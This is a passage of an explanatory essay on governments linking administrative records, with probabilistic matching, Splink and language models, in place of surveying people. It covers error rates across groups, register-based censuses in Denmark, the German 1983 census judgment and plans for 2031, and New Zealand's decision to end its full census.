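# When governments use AI to link records instead of asking people

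## How governments ask people, and how they link records instead

Governments learn about the people they govern in two main ways. They can put a question to the people concerned and use the answers, which is direct consultation in the broad sense, whether the question stands on a census form or comes up at a public hearing. They can also look in records they already hold. Tax offices, hospitals, schools and benefit agencies keep files in order to run their services, and once somebody reuses such a file for another purpose, statisticians call it administrative data. One file rarely holds enough. The tax office has incomes and no diagnoses, the hospital has diagnoses and no incomes, so somebody has to decide which entries in the two files belong to the same person. That work is record linkage. (Software vendors often sell it as entity resolution.)

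Linkage can wrongly join two people's records (a false link) or fail to join records that belong to the same person (a missed link). Both errors matter more when governments link records instead of asking people, because people who never see a form have no chance to refuse it or to notice a mistake on it.

### Facts, needs and preferences

In a census, governments ask every household the same short list of questions, and answering is usually a legal duty. In a sample survey, they ask part of the population a longer list and use the answers to estimate the rest. They also ask questions through benefit applications, where claimants report their income and household. In a consultation, an agency publishes a proposal and takes comments from anyone who chooses to write, so it learns the arguments but gets no reliable count of who holds them. A vote provides a count but doesn't record people's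 reasons.

The information a government wants can also vary between facts, needs and preferences. Facts include where a person lives, how old she is and what she earned last year, and somebody else could in principle check them. A need is something she lacks, such as food, heating or care, and identifying it takes some knowledge of how she lives and some judgement about what counts as enough. A preference is what she would choose. Censuses mostly collect facts, votes collect preferences, and a benefit form collects facts as evidence of a need.

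Existing records cover facts best, because some agency has usually had to establish them already. Needs enter the records when people apply for help, see a doctor or fall behind on the rent, so a household that does none of these appears to need nothing. Preferences hardly appear in administrative data, so an official who does not ask people what they want has to infer it from their behaviour or, more recently, from synthetic respondents, which are language models prompted to answer a survey as a described person would.

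Even some facts are hard to get from anyone but the person they describe. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, 2025) compared the ethnicity in English health records with the answers in Census 2021. The two agreed in at most 6% of cases in the Gypsy or Irish Traveller category and at most 19% in the Other Black category. A clinic can copy a birth date from a certificate, but it has no certificate for ethnicity, so the accuracy of the entry depends on whether and how someone asked the patient.

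Linkage can also reach eligible people who don't fill in an application form. The London borough of Lewisham used it to find and enrol more than 500 more families who qualified for free school meals, according to the list of users in the British Ministry of Justice's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*. The stakes of a mistake are low here, since a child enrolled in error simply receives free lunches.

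### From two files to one

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has described in detail how it linked Census 2021 for England and Wales to the Personal Demographics Service, the National Health Service (NHS) file of patients' names, birth dates, sexes and addresses. The ONS wanted to attach an NHS number to each person's census answers so that researchers could study how illness and death differ between groups. This linkage added to a census, but an office that wanted to replace its census form with linked records would need the same steps.

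The team first cleaned the data by coding sex as a number, removing characters that were not letters, splitting double names into their parts and adding a table of nicknames. It then applied 37 fixed rules, from the strictest to the loosest. The strictest required the same first name, middle name, surname, birth date, postcode and sex, and produced 24 million links. Looser rules allowed a misspelt letter, a swapped day and month of birth, or a postcode from a year earlier. Each rule checked only whether a pair of records met its conditions, without using probability or machine learning.

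About 2.95 million census records satisfied none of the rules, and for these the team used a statistical model, which scores pairs of records. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) used a practice file of 50,000 records of historical persons, which makes about 1.25 billion possible pairs. They scored only the roughly 478,000 pairs that agreed on something quick to check, such as surname and birth date, or the first three letters of the forename and the first four of the surname. Statisticians call this step blocking. A true pair that fails every blocking rule never gets a score, even if a person who saw both records would easily match them. ONS blocked on year of birth and postcode, allowing an alternative postcode and the postcode from a year before. All 37 of its fixed rules also required some agreement of postcode or address. Presumably,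 a person whose health record still had a much older address had little chance of being linked at either stage.

The software next compares each candidate pair field by field. Names usually get partial credit for similar spelling. One common measure, Jaro–Winkler similarity, runs from 0 to 1. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gives an example of where it fails: Robert and Roberta, probably two different people, score 0.97, while Robert and Bob, which can be the same person's name, score 0.50.

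### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The usual way to combine these comparisons into one score comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts that they formalised earlier work by Howard Newcombe and others. For each field, the method uses m, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* explains m as a measure of data quality, since typing errors, marriages and house moves all lower it, and u as a measure of coincidence. For example, two strangers share a sex about half the time but almost never share a birth date.

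The score starts at the base-2 logarithm of the prior odds, which are the odds that two records match before any fields are compared. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* gives the same two formulas for finding duplicate entries in the state's immunisation registry. Each point added to the score doubles the odds of a match, and each point subtracted halves them. A total of M points corresponds to a match probability of 2^M/(1 + 2^M).

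Suppose, as an invented example, that the prior odds of a match are one in a million, which gives a starting score of −19.93. These are roughly the odds for a clerk who holds one record and knows that its match is somewhere in a file of a million people. Surname has m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, birth date has m = 0.98 and u = 0.0001, and postcode has m = 0.8 and u = 0.001. Surname and birth date agree in every row. In the rows with a common surname, u for surname rises to 0.05, meaning that one stranger in twenty shares it.

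| Case | Surname | Birth date | Postcode | Total with prior | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | +6.57 | +13.26 | +9.64 | +9.54 | 99.9% |
| Same postcode, common surname | +4.25 | +13.26 | +9.64 | +7.22 | 99.3% |
| Different postcode | +6.57 | +13.26 | −2.32 | −2.42 | 16% |
| Different postcode, common surname | +4.25 | +13.26 | −2.32 | −4.74 | 4% |

Moving house lowers the score by about 12 points, which divides the odds of a match by roughly 4,000. A common surname barely changes the probability of a match for someone who has stayed put, but it lowers a mover's from 16% to 4%. Adding a forename that agrees, with the same m and u as the rarer surname, would raise the mover to about 95% and the mover with the common surname to about 78%, still below the cut-offs that offices tend to use. The value of m is also unfair to some groups because it is an average over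 everyone. A value of 0.8 allows for one true pair in five to have different postcodes, but the share may be far higher among students or tenants on short leases. A changed postcode would then be much weaker evidence against a match than the formula assumes.

Adding up the points is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another. Twins who live with their parents, for example, share a surname, birth date and postcode, so the first row of the table would give 99.9% confidence that they are one person.

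Common names make it hard to link records from old American censuses, which gave people no identifying number. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) used two methods to link boys in the censuses of 1870 to 1940 to their records as adults. The more cautious method linked 17% of them, and the other linked 52%. Most of the boys who weren't linked had at least two possible matches too alike to choose between, and few had no possible match. Sons from literate households were linked more often, perhaps because their parents chose rarer names.

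### Drawing the line, and checking by hand

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs for deciding whether a pair of records matches. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains that a pair above the upper cut-off counts as a match, a pair below the lower one counts as a non-match, and the pairs in between stay undecided. A clerk would review the undecided pairs. Fellegi and Sunter also proved that, for chosen error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided.

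After spot-checks, ONS accepted pairs with a match probability of at least 0.90 and a weight of at least 14.5, and rejected the rest. The model linked 508,353 census records this way. The fixed rules, which a person could write on a few sheets of paper, linked 54.6 million, more than 99% of the combined total.

Where the line sits decides which mistakes an office makes. Precision is the share of links that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that the linkage finds. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, tried a commercial matching system on the patients of two neighbouring hospital groups in Los Angeles. At its strictest setting they estimated a precision of 100% and a recall of 31%. At the most permissive, precision was 98.7% and recall 97%. (They measured recall against everything that this system or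 a rival had found, so a match that both overlooked does not count.)

Estimates like these depend on people checking samples of record pairs. At ONS, reviewers found 47 false links among 7,447 made by the fixed rules and 164 among 4,232 made by the model. They assumed, without checking, that links from the two strictest rules were correct. The resulting estimate of precision is 99.95%, which means about 27,000 false links among 55 million. The estimated recall of 99.99% is less reliable. Only 95.75% of census records were linked, and reviewers looked for missed links only among pairs that the model had scored and rejected, so the estimate leaves out people whose two records never became a candidate pair.

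Some of the unlinked people may not be in the health file. ONS had this problem when it linked the census to its Demographic Index, which combines health, education and employment records. *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data*, by Plachta and Collyer, describes the index as an attempt to create one cluster of records for each person in England and Wales. Just 0.8% of census records had no match in the index, and ONS could not tell which of these people were missing from the index and which were in it but had not been linked.

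Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used 62,000 pairs that two reviewers had judged separately, and the two agreed on 96.1% of them. Checking is also slow, which tempts offices to do less of it. In the test by Lam and colleagues, reviewing about 7% of candidate pairs instead of 23% roughly doubled the error in the estimated overall match rate, with the worst losses among pairs with middling scores. They recommend choosing the sample to suit the purpose. For example, an audit of unequal treatment should oversample minority groups, because otherwise the sample will include too few of their records to detect it.

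### Splink and its users

ONS ran Splink, a free program by the Ministry of Justice, on its leftover records. The ministry's team had tried existing packages and found none that could handle tens or hundreds of millions of records, according to its *Splink Master Record*, an entry in the British government's public register of algorithmic tools. Splink can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. It is harder to run it every week in a way that lets staff audit the results and recover from a bad run, as the Ministry of Justice (2026) explains in an account of its own system.

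Public bodies outside the justice system also link records. The Ministry of Defence uses Splink to check applicants for its veterans' card against historic records. Gateshead Council is bringing together its records of each resident's debts, and Chile's health ministry has worked with University College London on migrants' access to vaccination. Some users link companies instead of people. The Department for Business and Trade's *building a reusable data matching product* (2025) describes both a simple rule that treats two firms as one if their cleaned names and postcodes match, and Splink models that give each pair a score from 0 to 1.

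The Ministry of Justice itself uses Splink to join court, prison and probation records each week for research. Court staff also use it to find the probation records of people due to be sentenced. In a pilot in Essex, it finds the police numbers of people on probation, and officials send those numbers to the police every day to learn of any arrests. Most matching is automatic, though in some uses a member of staff picks from a list of possible matches. The fields used to match prison files include ethnicity, nationality, height and weight.

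Splink has no complaints procedure of its own. The stated reason is that it "does not directly make decisions about individuals". People can complain through the justice system's ordinary channels, and staff who find a wrong link can manually override it so that it does not recur. The stated reason seems weak in the Essex case. If the program attaches the wrong police number to a woman on probation, officials ask about someone else's arrests, and she would have to find out about the error before she could complain.

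### Where machine learning comes in

Splink can estimate m and u without labelled examples, using a method called expectation–maximisation. It starts from rough values, works out how likely each pair is to be a match, recounts how often each field agrees among the likely matches and the likely non-matches, and repeats until the values stop changing much. The ministry classes this as unsupervised learning. Whether Splink counts as "AI" is mostly a question of terminology, since the result is a short table of probabilities that anyone can read.

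Machine learning plays a larger part when a program classifies the pairs itself. The commercial system in Los Angeles used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees fitted to examples. It was compared with the rule-based module that both hospital groups already used. At the middle setting, the learned system had a recall of 92.2%, against 61.5% for the rules, with almost the same precision. Bell and colleagues found that the gap arose most often because the learned system used Social Security numbers and the rules did not, so some of its advantage came from having more data.

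Language models can also compare names. Dasanaike built a linkage program from models that turn text into numbers according to its meaning, and tested it against Splink and a similar package, fastLink. One task was to search a file of a million records for North Carolina voters who had changed address. Every method linked nearly all of them correctly. The comparison used only names and year of birth, so differing addresses could not prevent a match. When some of the voters had no true match in the file and each program used its default cut-off, the older packages did better. When the same name appeared in different scripts, such as Arabic and Latin, the older packages found few of the matches and the new program found many. The new program could help a government that serves recent immigrants a good deal, but it adds little where files are already clean, standardised and in one alphabet.

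Asking a language model directly whether a record belongs to a person introduces a new kind of error. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a new record together with records already linked to one identity, and varied only how many of the linked records the model saw. When the models saw sixteen linked records instead of one, false matches between similarly named entities rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. A single false link also made each model more likely to accept further records from the same wrong entity. A Fellegi–Sunter score depends on the two records being compared, so it does not change as the file grows. The test used French companies, not people, though files on people also grow as records are added. The effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data where one full address identified the firm. Setting the cut-off on labelled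 data let five of the models find 1.3 to 2.1 times as many of the true matches, with no detectable loss of precision.

An attribute that no linked file contains can still be predicted. American researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from the racial mix of people with the same surname and of the person's neighbourhood. Dasanaike tested a version that adds first and middle names on a sample of Florida voters with equal numbers from four groups. It was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which used full name and county. Gemini correctly identified 82% of Black voters, the older method 67%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini only 49%, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice between old and new methods. The census tables behind the older method also omit names with fewer than 100 bearers. *Using Embedding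 Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) found that in Florida and North Carolina, Hispanic voters made up 10% of people whose surnames were in the tables and 28% of those whose first name was listed but whose surname was not.

All these accuracy figures could be calculated only because both states record the race that voters report when they register, so the guesses can be compared with voters' own answers.

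### Whose records fail to link

Linkage errors were unequal across groups before machine learning was used to link records. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* reported in 2015 that, in records of children in English intensive care, the odds of a missed link were 3.59 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and the odds of a false link were 4.12 times as high. *Data Linkage*, a 2010 review, compared fourteen studies, of which seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. The explanations were mostly ordinary, such as treatment at hospitals that kept less complete data, or a missing Social Security number.

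Newer evidence from Barboi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They applied a Fellegi–Sunter model to four sets of health records in Indiana. Recall across racial groups ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, although their abstract gives the lowest value as 0.85. Those ranges reflect differences between datasets as well as between groups, and the datasets account for much of the spread. Linkage was worse in the newborn-screening file than in the main hospital file for White, Black and Asian children alike. Poor records make linkage worse for everyone in them, but some groups appear in those records more often.

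Women are harder to match where they change surname at marriage. In *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, men were more likely than women to be matched correctly, and 64.7% of the people who were not had surnames that did not match at all. In the ONS linkage of census and health records, the most underrepresented groups were people in their twenties, men, ethnic minorities, and residents of London or Cardiff. The widest gap is for recent immigrants. ONS also follows a sample of people from one census to the next, and it found 90.0% of them in Census 2021, but only 45.2% of those who had immigrated since 2011. Part of that gap is not linkage error, because some had left the country without the health service knowing and others had not returned a census form.

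Statisticians can correct some of this afterwards. The US Census Bureau links its surveys to tax and other records through an identifier that it tries to assign to each person, and its success rate varies widely between social groups. A working paper from the bureau, *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), showed that a sample of only successfully linked people overstates average earnings, and that giving more weight to the kinds of people who are missing can reduce the bias.

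Reweighting works for an average. Members of the public who discussed health-data linkage with NHS England worried more about profiling and decisions about individuals. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* sensibly concludes that an error rate tolerable in research may be intolerable in a service. Reweighting does not help a household that is dropped from a list because a program mistook one of its members for somebody else, as happened to families in the Indian state of Telangana who lost their food rations.

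## Denmark and Germany: whether registers may replace the census form

Counting the population is one of the safer uses of linked records in place of questions, because a census mostly produces totals. Denmark has used a register-based census since 1981, counting people from linked administrative registers instead of sending every household a questionnaire. West Germany tried to hold an ordinary census in 1983, but it faced a boycott and the Federal Constitutional Court then halted it. Germany now wants to hold a register-based census in 2031, but its statisticians have far less to work with than the Danes had.

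### How Denmark gave up the form

According to the IIVRS, an international institute for civil registration, Danish municipalities started their population registers from a general census in 1924. Local governments were growing and needed to know whom to tax. The clergy then reported births, names and deaths to the municipalities.

In 1964 Ingvar Ohlsson, the head of Statistics Sweden, told a meeting of Nordic statisticians in Copenhagen how registers could replace repeated questioning. *The importance of the archive statistical idea* recounts his example of education. Statisticians would take each person's schooling from the last census, keep it in a register under a personal identifier, and add new qualifications as schools and universities reported them. Ohlsson also passed on a complaint from respondents, who wanted to know why they were being asked for information they had already given.

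Denmark built up its system of registers over the next seventeen years. In April 1968 it set up the Civil Registration System, which registered everyone alive and living in the country (Pedersen, Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2006, *The Danish Civil Registration System*). Each person has a ten-digit number that all public authorities use. Anyone who moves house must tell the municipality within five days. Statistics Denmark's chronology lists the later steps: a law on a central business register in 1975, the first population census from registers in 1976, a register of buildings and dwellings in 1977, and the first population and housing census entirely from registers in 1981.

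The method is simple once the registers exist. Statisticians take everyone whom the population register lists as resident on census day. Each person's address links them to the dwelling register, which records the size and type of the home, and people registered at the same dwelling can be treated as a household. The personal number, which Lars Thygesen of Statistics Denmark calls the key of the whole system, links each person to tax and employment files. The employer's entry in the business register then supplies the industry and place of work. Each join matches identical numbers by a fixed rule, so it needs neither machine learning nor the statistical matching that British statisticians had to use.

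No household has to fill in a form, and the office can repeat the count as often as it likes. Researchers also benefit greatly, because epidemiologists can link each person's records without ambiguity. By January 2014 the population register had covered 9.5 million people, including those who had since died or emigrated. But residents don't consent to each use of their records. They can correct a wrong address with the municipality, but they may never learn of a mistake in their employer's entry.

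### What the registers leave out

The 1950 Danish census form asked about religion, according to RootsWeb's *Danish census FAQ*, a guide for genealogists. The population register records whether a person belongs to the Church of Denmark, because members pay a church tax, but not whether that person is Muslim or Catholic, or holds any religious belief.

Denmark's registers don't record ethnicity as people would describe it themselves. Statistics Denmark instead classifies a person born in Denmark as a "descendant" of immigrants if neither parent is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark. Someone whose grandparents came from Turkey, but whose mother was born in Copenhagen and is a Danish citizen, counts as being of Danish origin, whatever that person would have written on a form. The registers also don't record which languages people speak at home.

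Countries that count from registers can fill some of the gap with a sample survey on topics that the registers lack or cover badly, as N-IUSSP's *Modernizing the census in Europe* explains, or they can put the extra questions to everybody, which costs more. A sample works well for national figures but badly for small places. A survey of 10,000 Danes, for example, reaches roughly one person in 600, so a town of 3,000 would contribute about five people, too few for a school to learn how many local families speak Arabic.

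Few countries have replaced the census form entirely with registers, as Denmark has. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025) covers the census methods of 137 countries and areas, about two-thirds of the some 204 that held a census between 2015 and 2024. Of the 137, 95 took a traditional census of every household, 25 combined registers with field enumeration or a sample survey, and 17 used registers alone. Twelve of the 17 are in Europe, and the others are Greenland, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Every country in Africa and Oceania that answered took a traditional census, though New Zealand has since decided to give up its full census.

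### The German boycott and the judgment of 1983

West Germany's parliament passed its Census Act unanimously in 1982. The Act required residents to answer questions about their religious affiliation, education, job, journey to work, home and rent, or face a fine. Citizens' groups called for a boycott. Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge* reports that the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census on 13 April 1983, two weeks before census day, and gave its final judgment on 15 December.

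In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court attributed some of the alarm to misunderstandings about the survey, but also took it seriously. The judges wrote that only experts could now fully grasp what data processing made possible, so people might well fear that someone was compiling profiles of them. Computers could store a fact indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds and combine it with facts from elsewhere. Since a harmless detail might become revealing in combination, the court concluded that no personal data could be assumed to be insignificant under automatic processing.

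The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of human dignity and free personal development. This right lets individuals decide, in principle, whether their data is disclosed and how it is used. The court reasoned that people who don't know what the authorities have on file may avoid anything that could attract attention, and may stay away from a demonstration if they expect someone to record their presence. It thought this would harm democracy as well as the individuals themselves.

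Parliament may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate law with safeguards against abuse. On that basis the court allowed every census question, including the one on religious affiliation, as long as parliament added further rules, such as requirements to delete names early and tell people their rights in writing. The museum's summary that the court struck down the law as unconstitutional therefore overstates the ruling. The court struck down only three subsections, which covered what officials could do with the answers afterwards.

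### Why census answers may not correct the registers

The court voided section 9(1) of the Act, which allowed municipalities to compare census answers with their registers of residents and to correct the registers. This would have spared people from reporting the same change twice, but the court found that it violated purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not freely be used for another.

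The judges restricted the use of personal data more strictly for administration than for statistics. An authority that collects personal data to do its job, such as assessing taxes, may use them only for purposes that a statute spells out, and may not stockpile them for purposes not yet defined. A census can't be limited this way, because planners will later need answers to questions they haven't thought of. Statisticians may therefore use census data for many purposes, but they must keep individual answers confidential, delete names and other identifiers as soon as possible and make the rest anonymous.

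Correcting the registers would have undone this arrangement. Registry offices had to share their data with other authorities, so people who filled in the form could not have known who would receive their answers or how they would be used. The Act forbade officials to take measures against people based on their answers, but the court found this protection too weak. It also struck down the transfer of individual records without names to ministries and municipalities, partly because the law left unclear whether they could use the records for administration. The court upheld the transfer of records without names and addresses to researchers.

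There was also a practical reason, since accurate statistics depend on truthful answers. A tenant who had never registered at her flat would have good reason to lie if her census form were passed on to the town hall.

The court also did not accept that using the state's existing files would be less intrusive, even though nobody would have to answer questions. Linking the files would need technical and legal arrangements for assembling data on particular people. The judges reasoned that the census form alone could not produce a personality profile, but that this would change if the state could connect the answers to other authorities' records, for instance through a uniform personal identifier. Denmark had used such an identifier for fifteen years. The Nordic Labour Journal's *Denmark leads the way on statistics using microdata* says admiringly that with it "data can be combined in any way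 you wish", which is close to what the German judges feared.

None of this permanently rules out a register-based census. The judges based their view on the knowledge of the time and told parliament to consider, before ordering another full census, whether better methods had made such a census disproportionate. They prohibited moving personal data from statistics into administration, whereas a register-based census moves data from administration into statistics. European data protection law now treats statistical reuse as compatible with the data's original purpose, provided that there are safeguards. The identifier is the harder problem for Germany. In 2021 parliament decided to add the tax number to about 50 registers. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, had objected to the draft, arguing that it would help the state build profiles of everyone living in the country.

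### The censuses of 2011 and 2022

West Germany held a modified census in 1987. For the next one, in 2011, reunified Germany stopped sending a form to everybody and used a register-assisted census. Statisticians merged the municipal registers, removed duplicate entries, and sent interviewers to a sample of addresses. They did the same in 2022, with a sample of about 11.5 million people, roughly one in seven. In a separate survey, they asked owners about every home.

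The household sample was the only source of figures on employment and education, according to a report of the Bundestag's interior committee. The sample also let statisticians estimate how many people listed in the registers were no longer there (overcoverage) and how many people the registers left out (undercoverage).

Germany's 2022 census put the population at 82.7 million, about 1.4 million below the official running estimate. That estimate starts from the previous census, adds births and arrivals, and subtracts deaths and departures. Anyone who moves abroad without telling the registry office is still counted until the next census. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, point to foreign residents who left without deregistering as a major source of error. The gap in 2011 was about 1.5 million, but it had built up over 24 years in the west, compared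 with 11 years for the 2022 gap.

According to the statistics office for Berlin and Brandenburg, Germany's 2022 census gave almost every municipality a new official population, and municipal funding depends on that figure. Möglingen, a small town near Stuttgart, came out 652 residents short. Faulhaber (2026), in *Fehlerhafter Zensus*, puts the loss at €1.2 million a year, or about €1,840 for each missing resident. The town has hired lawyers and the surrounding district has also voted to sue, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Klage gegen Zensus*. The state's statistics office rejects the accusations. More than 500 municipalities are contesting their 2022 results.

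The 1983 judgment makes such disputes difficult to settle. An interviewer may discover that a family left its registered address years ago, but the statistics office is not allowed to tell the town hall, so the family stays in the register. The town also can't obtain a list of the residents the census failed to find. This protects people who answered honestly, but it also keeps the best evidence of register errors from the officials who could correct them.

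### The plan for 2031

The German government now wants to drop the household sample. A law of 2021 allowed statisticians to test a count from registers. According to the bill for that law, keeping the old method would be expensive and would probably fail to meet expected European demands for yearly population data. On 26 February 2026, Parliament voted to extend the tests to employment and education (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Registerzensuserprobungsgesetzes*, 2026). Under the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, registry offices must now deliver their data every year until the end of 2030. The government's case to the Bundestag was similar to what Ohlsson's respondents had wanted in 1964: lower cost, fewer compulsory questions and the "once only" principle, by which people should have to give the state a piece of information only once.

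The census itself needs a further law. On 22 June 2026 the interior ministry produced a draft for a census that an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register describes as "largely without surveys". It was still a draft in late November. Cities broadly support the idea. Deutscher Städtetag's *Registerzensus als Fundament für eine moderne Statistiklandschaft* (2026) calls for a register-based census in 2031 that needs no local survey offices. But the cities also want detailed local data on households and housing, which the registers provide poorly.

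Under the plan, the Federal Statistical Office, Destatis, would merge the municipal registers as before and then look for "signs of life". Staff would link residents to ten further registers, such as those for pension accounts, family benefits and driving licences, and check when each person last had contact with the authorities that keep them. Contact in the year before census day would suggest that the person still lives in Germany. If the registers gave different addresses for someone, a "residence analysis" would have to establish the right one.

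Destatis expects about 10 million cases of this kind, nearly as many as there were people in the 2022 household sample. Staff may settle many of them from the files. But ABV (2026), the association of pension schemes for doctors, lawyers and other professions, points out that section 16 of the draft provides for asking the person concerned when records conflict, and considers this an extra burden on citizens. Being asked is also a resident's only chance to find out that a record is wrong and say so.

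ABV wants its members' schemes left out, partly because they would have to pay for supplying the data. Its main technical objection is still a good one, because a monthly pension payment does not prove that the recipient lives at the registered address, or even that she is alive. Schnell and Weiand add that signs of residence in the registers are sparse and uneven. The driving-licence register has no addresses and records few events, and children appear only in the family benefits register. Estonia combines evidence from 14 registers into an index of residency, using much more frequent signs such as prescriptions and dental bills. Destatis has published no plan to do so.

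The tax number will not be in every register by 2031. Where it is missing, Destatis will have to link records using names, birth dates and similar details, and it has been testing Splink, the British program, to do this. Adding the number to old records also requires linkage. In a pilot with the national weapons register, officials could assign a number to only about 90% of people.

Schnell and Weiand tried to estimate the damage with a simulation. They built an artificial German population of 80.2 million, with households, married names and twins, and derived registers from it with realistic kinds of error. They then linked the registers, first by exact agreement and then with Splink, under 1,458 combinations of conditions. The table shows how many links were missed for a register that covers half the population. In the best case, 90% of records have the number, all are up to date and none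 is a duplicate. In the worst case, no records have the number, none has been updated and 1% are duplicates. The core details are forename, surname, birth date and sex, and the full set adds birth name, place and country of birth, and location.

| Level of data errors | Best case, full details | Best case, core details | Worst case, full details | Worst case, core details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 53,439 | 135,735 | 960,675 | 2,764,350 |
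| Medium | 120,945 | 450,630 | 1,212,247 | 3,515,691 |
| High | 365,196 | 731,874 | 1,946,974 | 4,915,298 |

False links were much rarer than missed ones, with about 61,000 at most in these scenarios, because the program was set to avoid them. Somebody would have to look into the missed links. Schnell and Weiand estimate that for 450,000 cases from a single register, this would cost at least €6.75 million in postal enquiries, or take about 66 people a year at fifteen minutes per case.

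These numbers depend heavily on a guess about how errors accumulate over time. Schnell and Weiand took error rates from a study of school pupils' records in Hamburg and multiplied them by 4, 8 or 16. Nobody outside the government can say which multiple is right, because Destatis has not published measures of its data quality. A resident whose pension record fails to match may still turn up in the tax files, but a child who appears only in the family-benefit register has no other record to match. Destatis tested the residence analysis on 100,000 cases in the summer of 2025 and will not publish the results before spring 2027.

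Better matching software would solve only part of the problem, because many records don't contain enough information to tell two people apart. Other parts of the census have no register to draw on. Germany lacks a register of dwellings, so Destatis will again survey all housing. The population registers don't show who lives together, so a procedure has to infer households. Destatis plans to use models for education and much of employment, but has not revealed how they work. They could be anything from simple rules to machine learning. If a model assigned someone the wrong qualification, that person would have no obvious way to find out.

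### Whether trust and a number are enough

It is tempting to conclude from Denmark that a country with high trust and a universal identity number has no need to ask. The number does help a lot. In Schnell and Weiand's regression, giving it to 90% of records cuts missed links by roughly 80%, other things being equal. (The cut falls short of 90% because they assumed, plausibly, that the records with the most errors are the likeliest to go without a number.)

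Matching identification numbers show that two records concern the same person, but both records can still be wrong. A student who rents a room in Leipzig but is still registered with her parents in Bavaria may have the Bavarian address in every file, so even perfect linkage would confirm the mistake. Schnell and Weiand suspect that such wrong registrations account for most coverage errors. In the 2022 census, an interviewer could find her by asking who lived in the flat.

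Denmark still asks people where they live each time they move, and statisticians reuse the answers to count the population. The accuracy of the count therefore depends on people reporting their moves, which a legal duty does not guarantee. Germans must also register their moves, yet Germany's population estimate was still off by 1.4 million.

A government could make up for poor reporting by checking more records of what people do, as Estonia does with prescriptions and dental bills. This would probably improve the German count. But it would also use medical visits as evidence of where someone lives, which a resident might reasonably find more intrusive than a short form every ten years. In 1983 the court doubted that linking files is less intrusive than asking people, and that doubt is still partly justified here.

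The four Gulf monarchies on the United Nations list suggest that a state can run a register-based census without politics like Denmark's. Trust matters more for whether people let themselves be registered. Estimates of the number of undocumented migrants in Germany range from 180,000 to 520,000. German censuses so far have not covered them, and a census that relies on signs of life can't find them because they have strong reasons to avoid leaving any.

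## New Zealand: the end of the full census

New Zealand has neither a population register nor a national identity number, so it was much worse placed than Denmark to give up the census form. Its government still announced in June 2025 that Stats NZ, the national statistics office, would cancel the full census due in 2028. From 2030 it would publish census figures every year, using administrative data, an annual sample survey and targeted work with groups that the records describe badly.

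The change needs a new law, which Parliament had not passed by the November 2026 election. Stats NZ has spent two years preparing not to hold a census in 2028, but without that law it is still legally required to hold one.

### Falling response and rising costs

In 2018 Stats NZ moved the census from paper to a mainly online form, and response fell steeply. According to Stats NZ's *Regulatory Impact Statement*, the official analysis behind the new plan, the first results came out late and the public lost some trust in them. Stats NZ added people who had not answered but whose records in other agencies it considered reliable, which brought the count to an estimated 98.6% of the population. The records had little on people's tribes, disabilities or housing conditions, so Stats NZ could not easily fill in those answers, and the 2018 figures on these subjects were poor, especially for Māori.

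For the 2023 census, Stats NZ planned from the start to combine forms with records. The response rate rose slightly but stayed well below its 2013 level, and it missed the targets for Māori, Pacific peoples and young adults. Of the people in the final file, 89% had answered and 11% were added from records, so the full census that New Zealand proposes to end already relied partly on records.

The census was also expensive. 1News' *Five-yearly census to be scrapped* (2025) gives the cost as NZ$104 million in 2013 and NZ$325 million in 2023, with NZ$400 million projected for the next one. The Spinoff puts the 2018 cost at NZ$123 million, so nearly all of the rise came between 2018 and 2023. Mark Sowden, then the Government Statistician, told a select committee that the cost rose because it was difficult to get people to take part. Stats NZ had doubled its field workers and done about five times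 as much community engagement. Cyclone Gabrielle added NZ$36 million. Stats NZ could have fined people who refused to answer, but it issued no infringement notices in 2023, citing a lack of resources.

The budget for the next census is NZ$227 million over five years, according to a Stats NZ reply that RNZ (2025) published. That is well below the projected NZ$400 million.

Household surveys have run into the same reluctance. Stats NZ staff now visit a home up to ten times to get enough answers, compared with up to three in 2006. This matters because the new plan still depends on a survey.

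### Building a population from files

In 2015 Stats NZ told ministers that a census based on records alone was not plausible. It also advised against a population register, which would have required a unique number for everyone. The December 2025 update of its *Technical feasibility* (2024) describes the method it developed instead.

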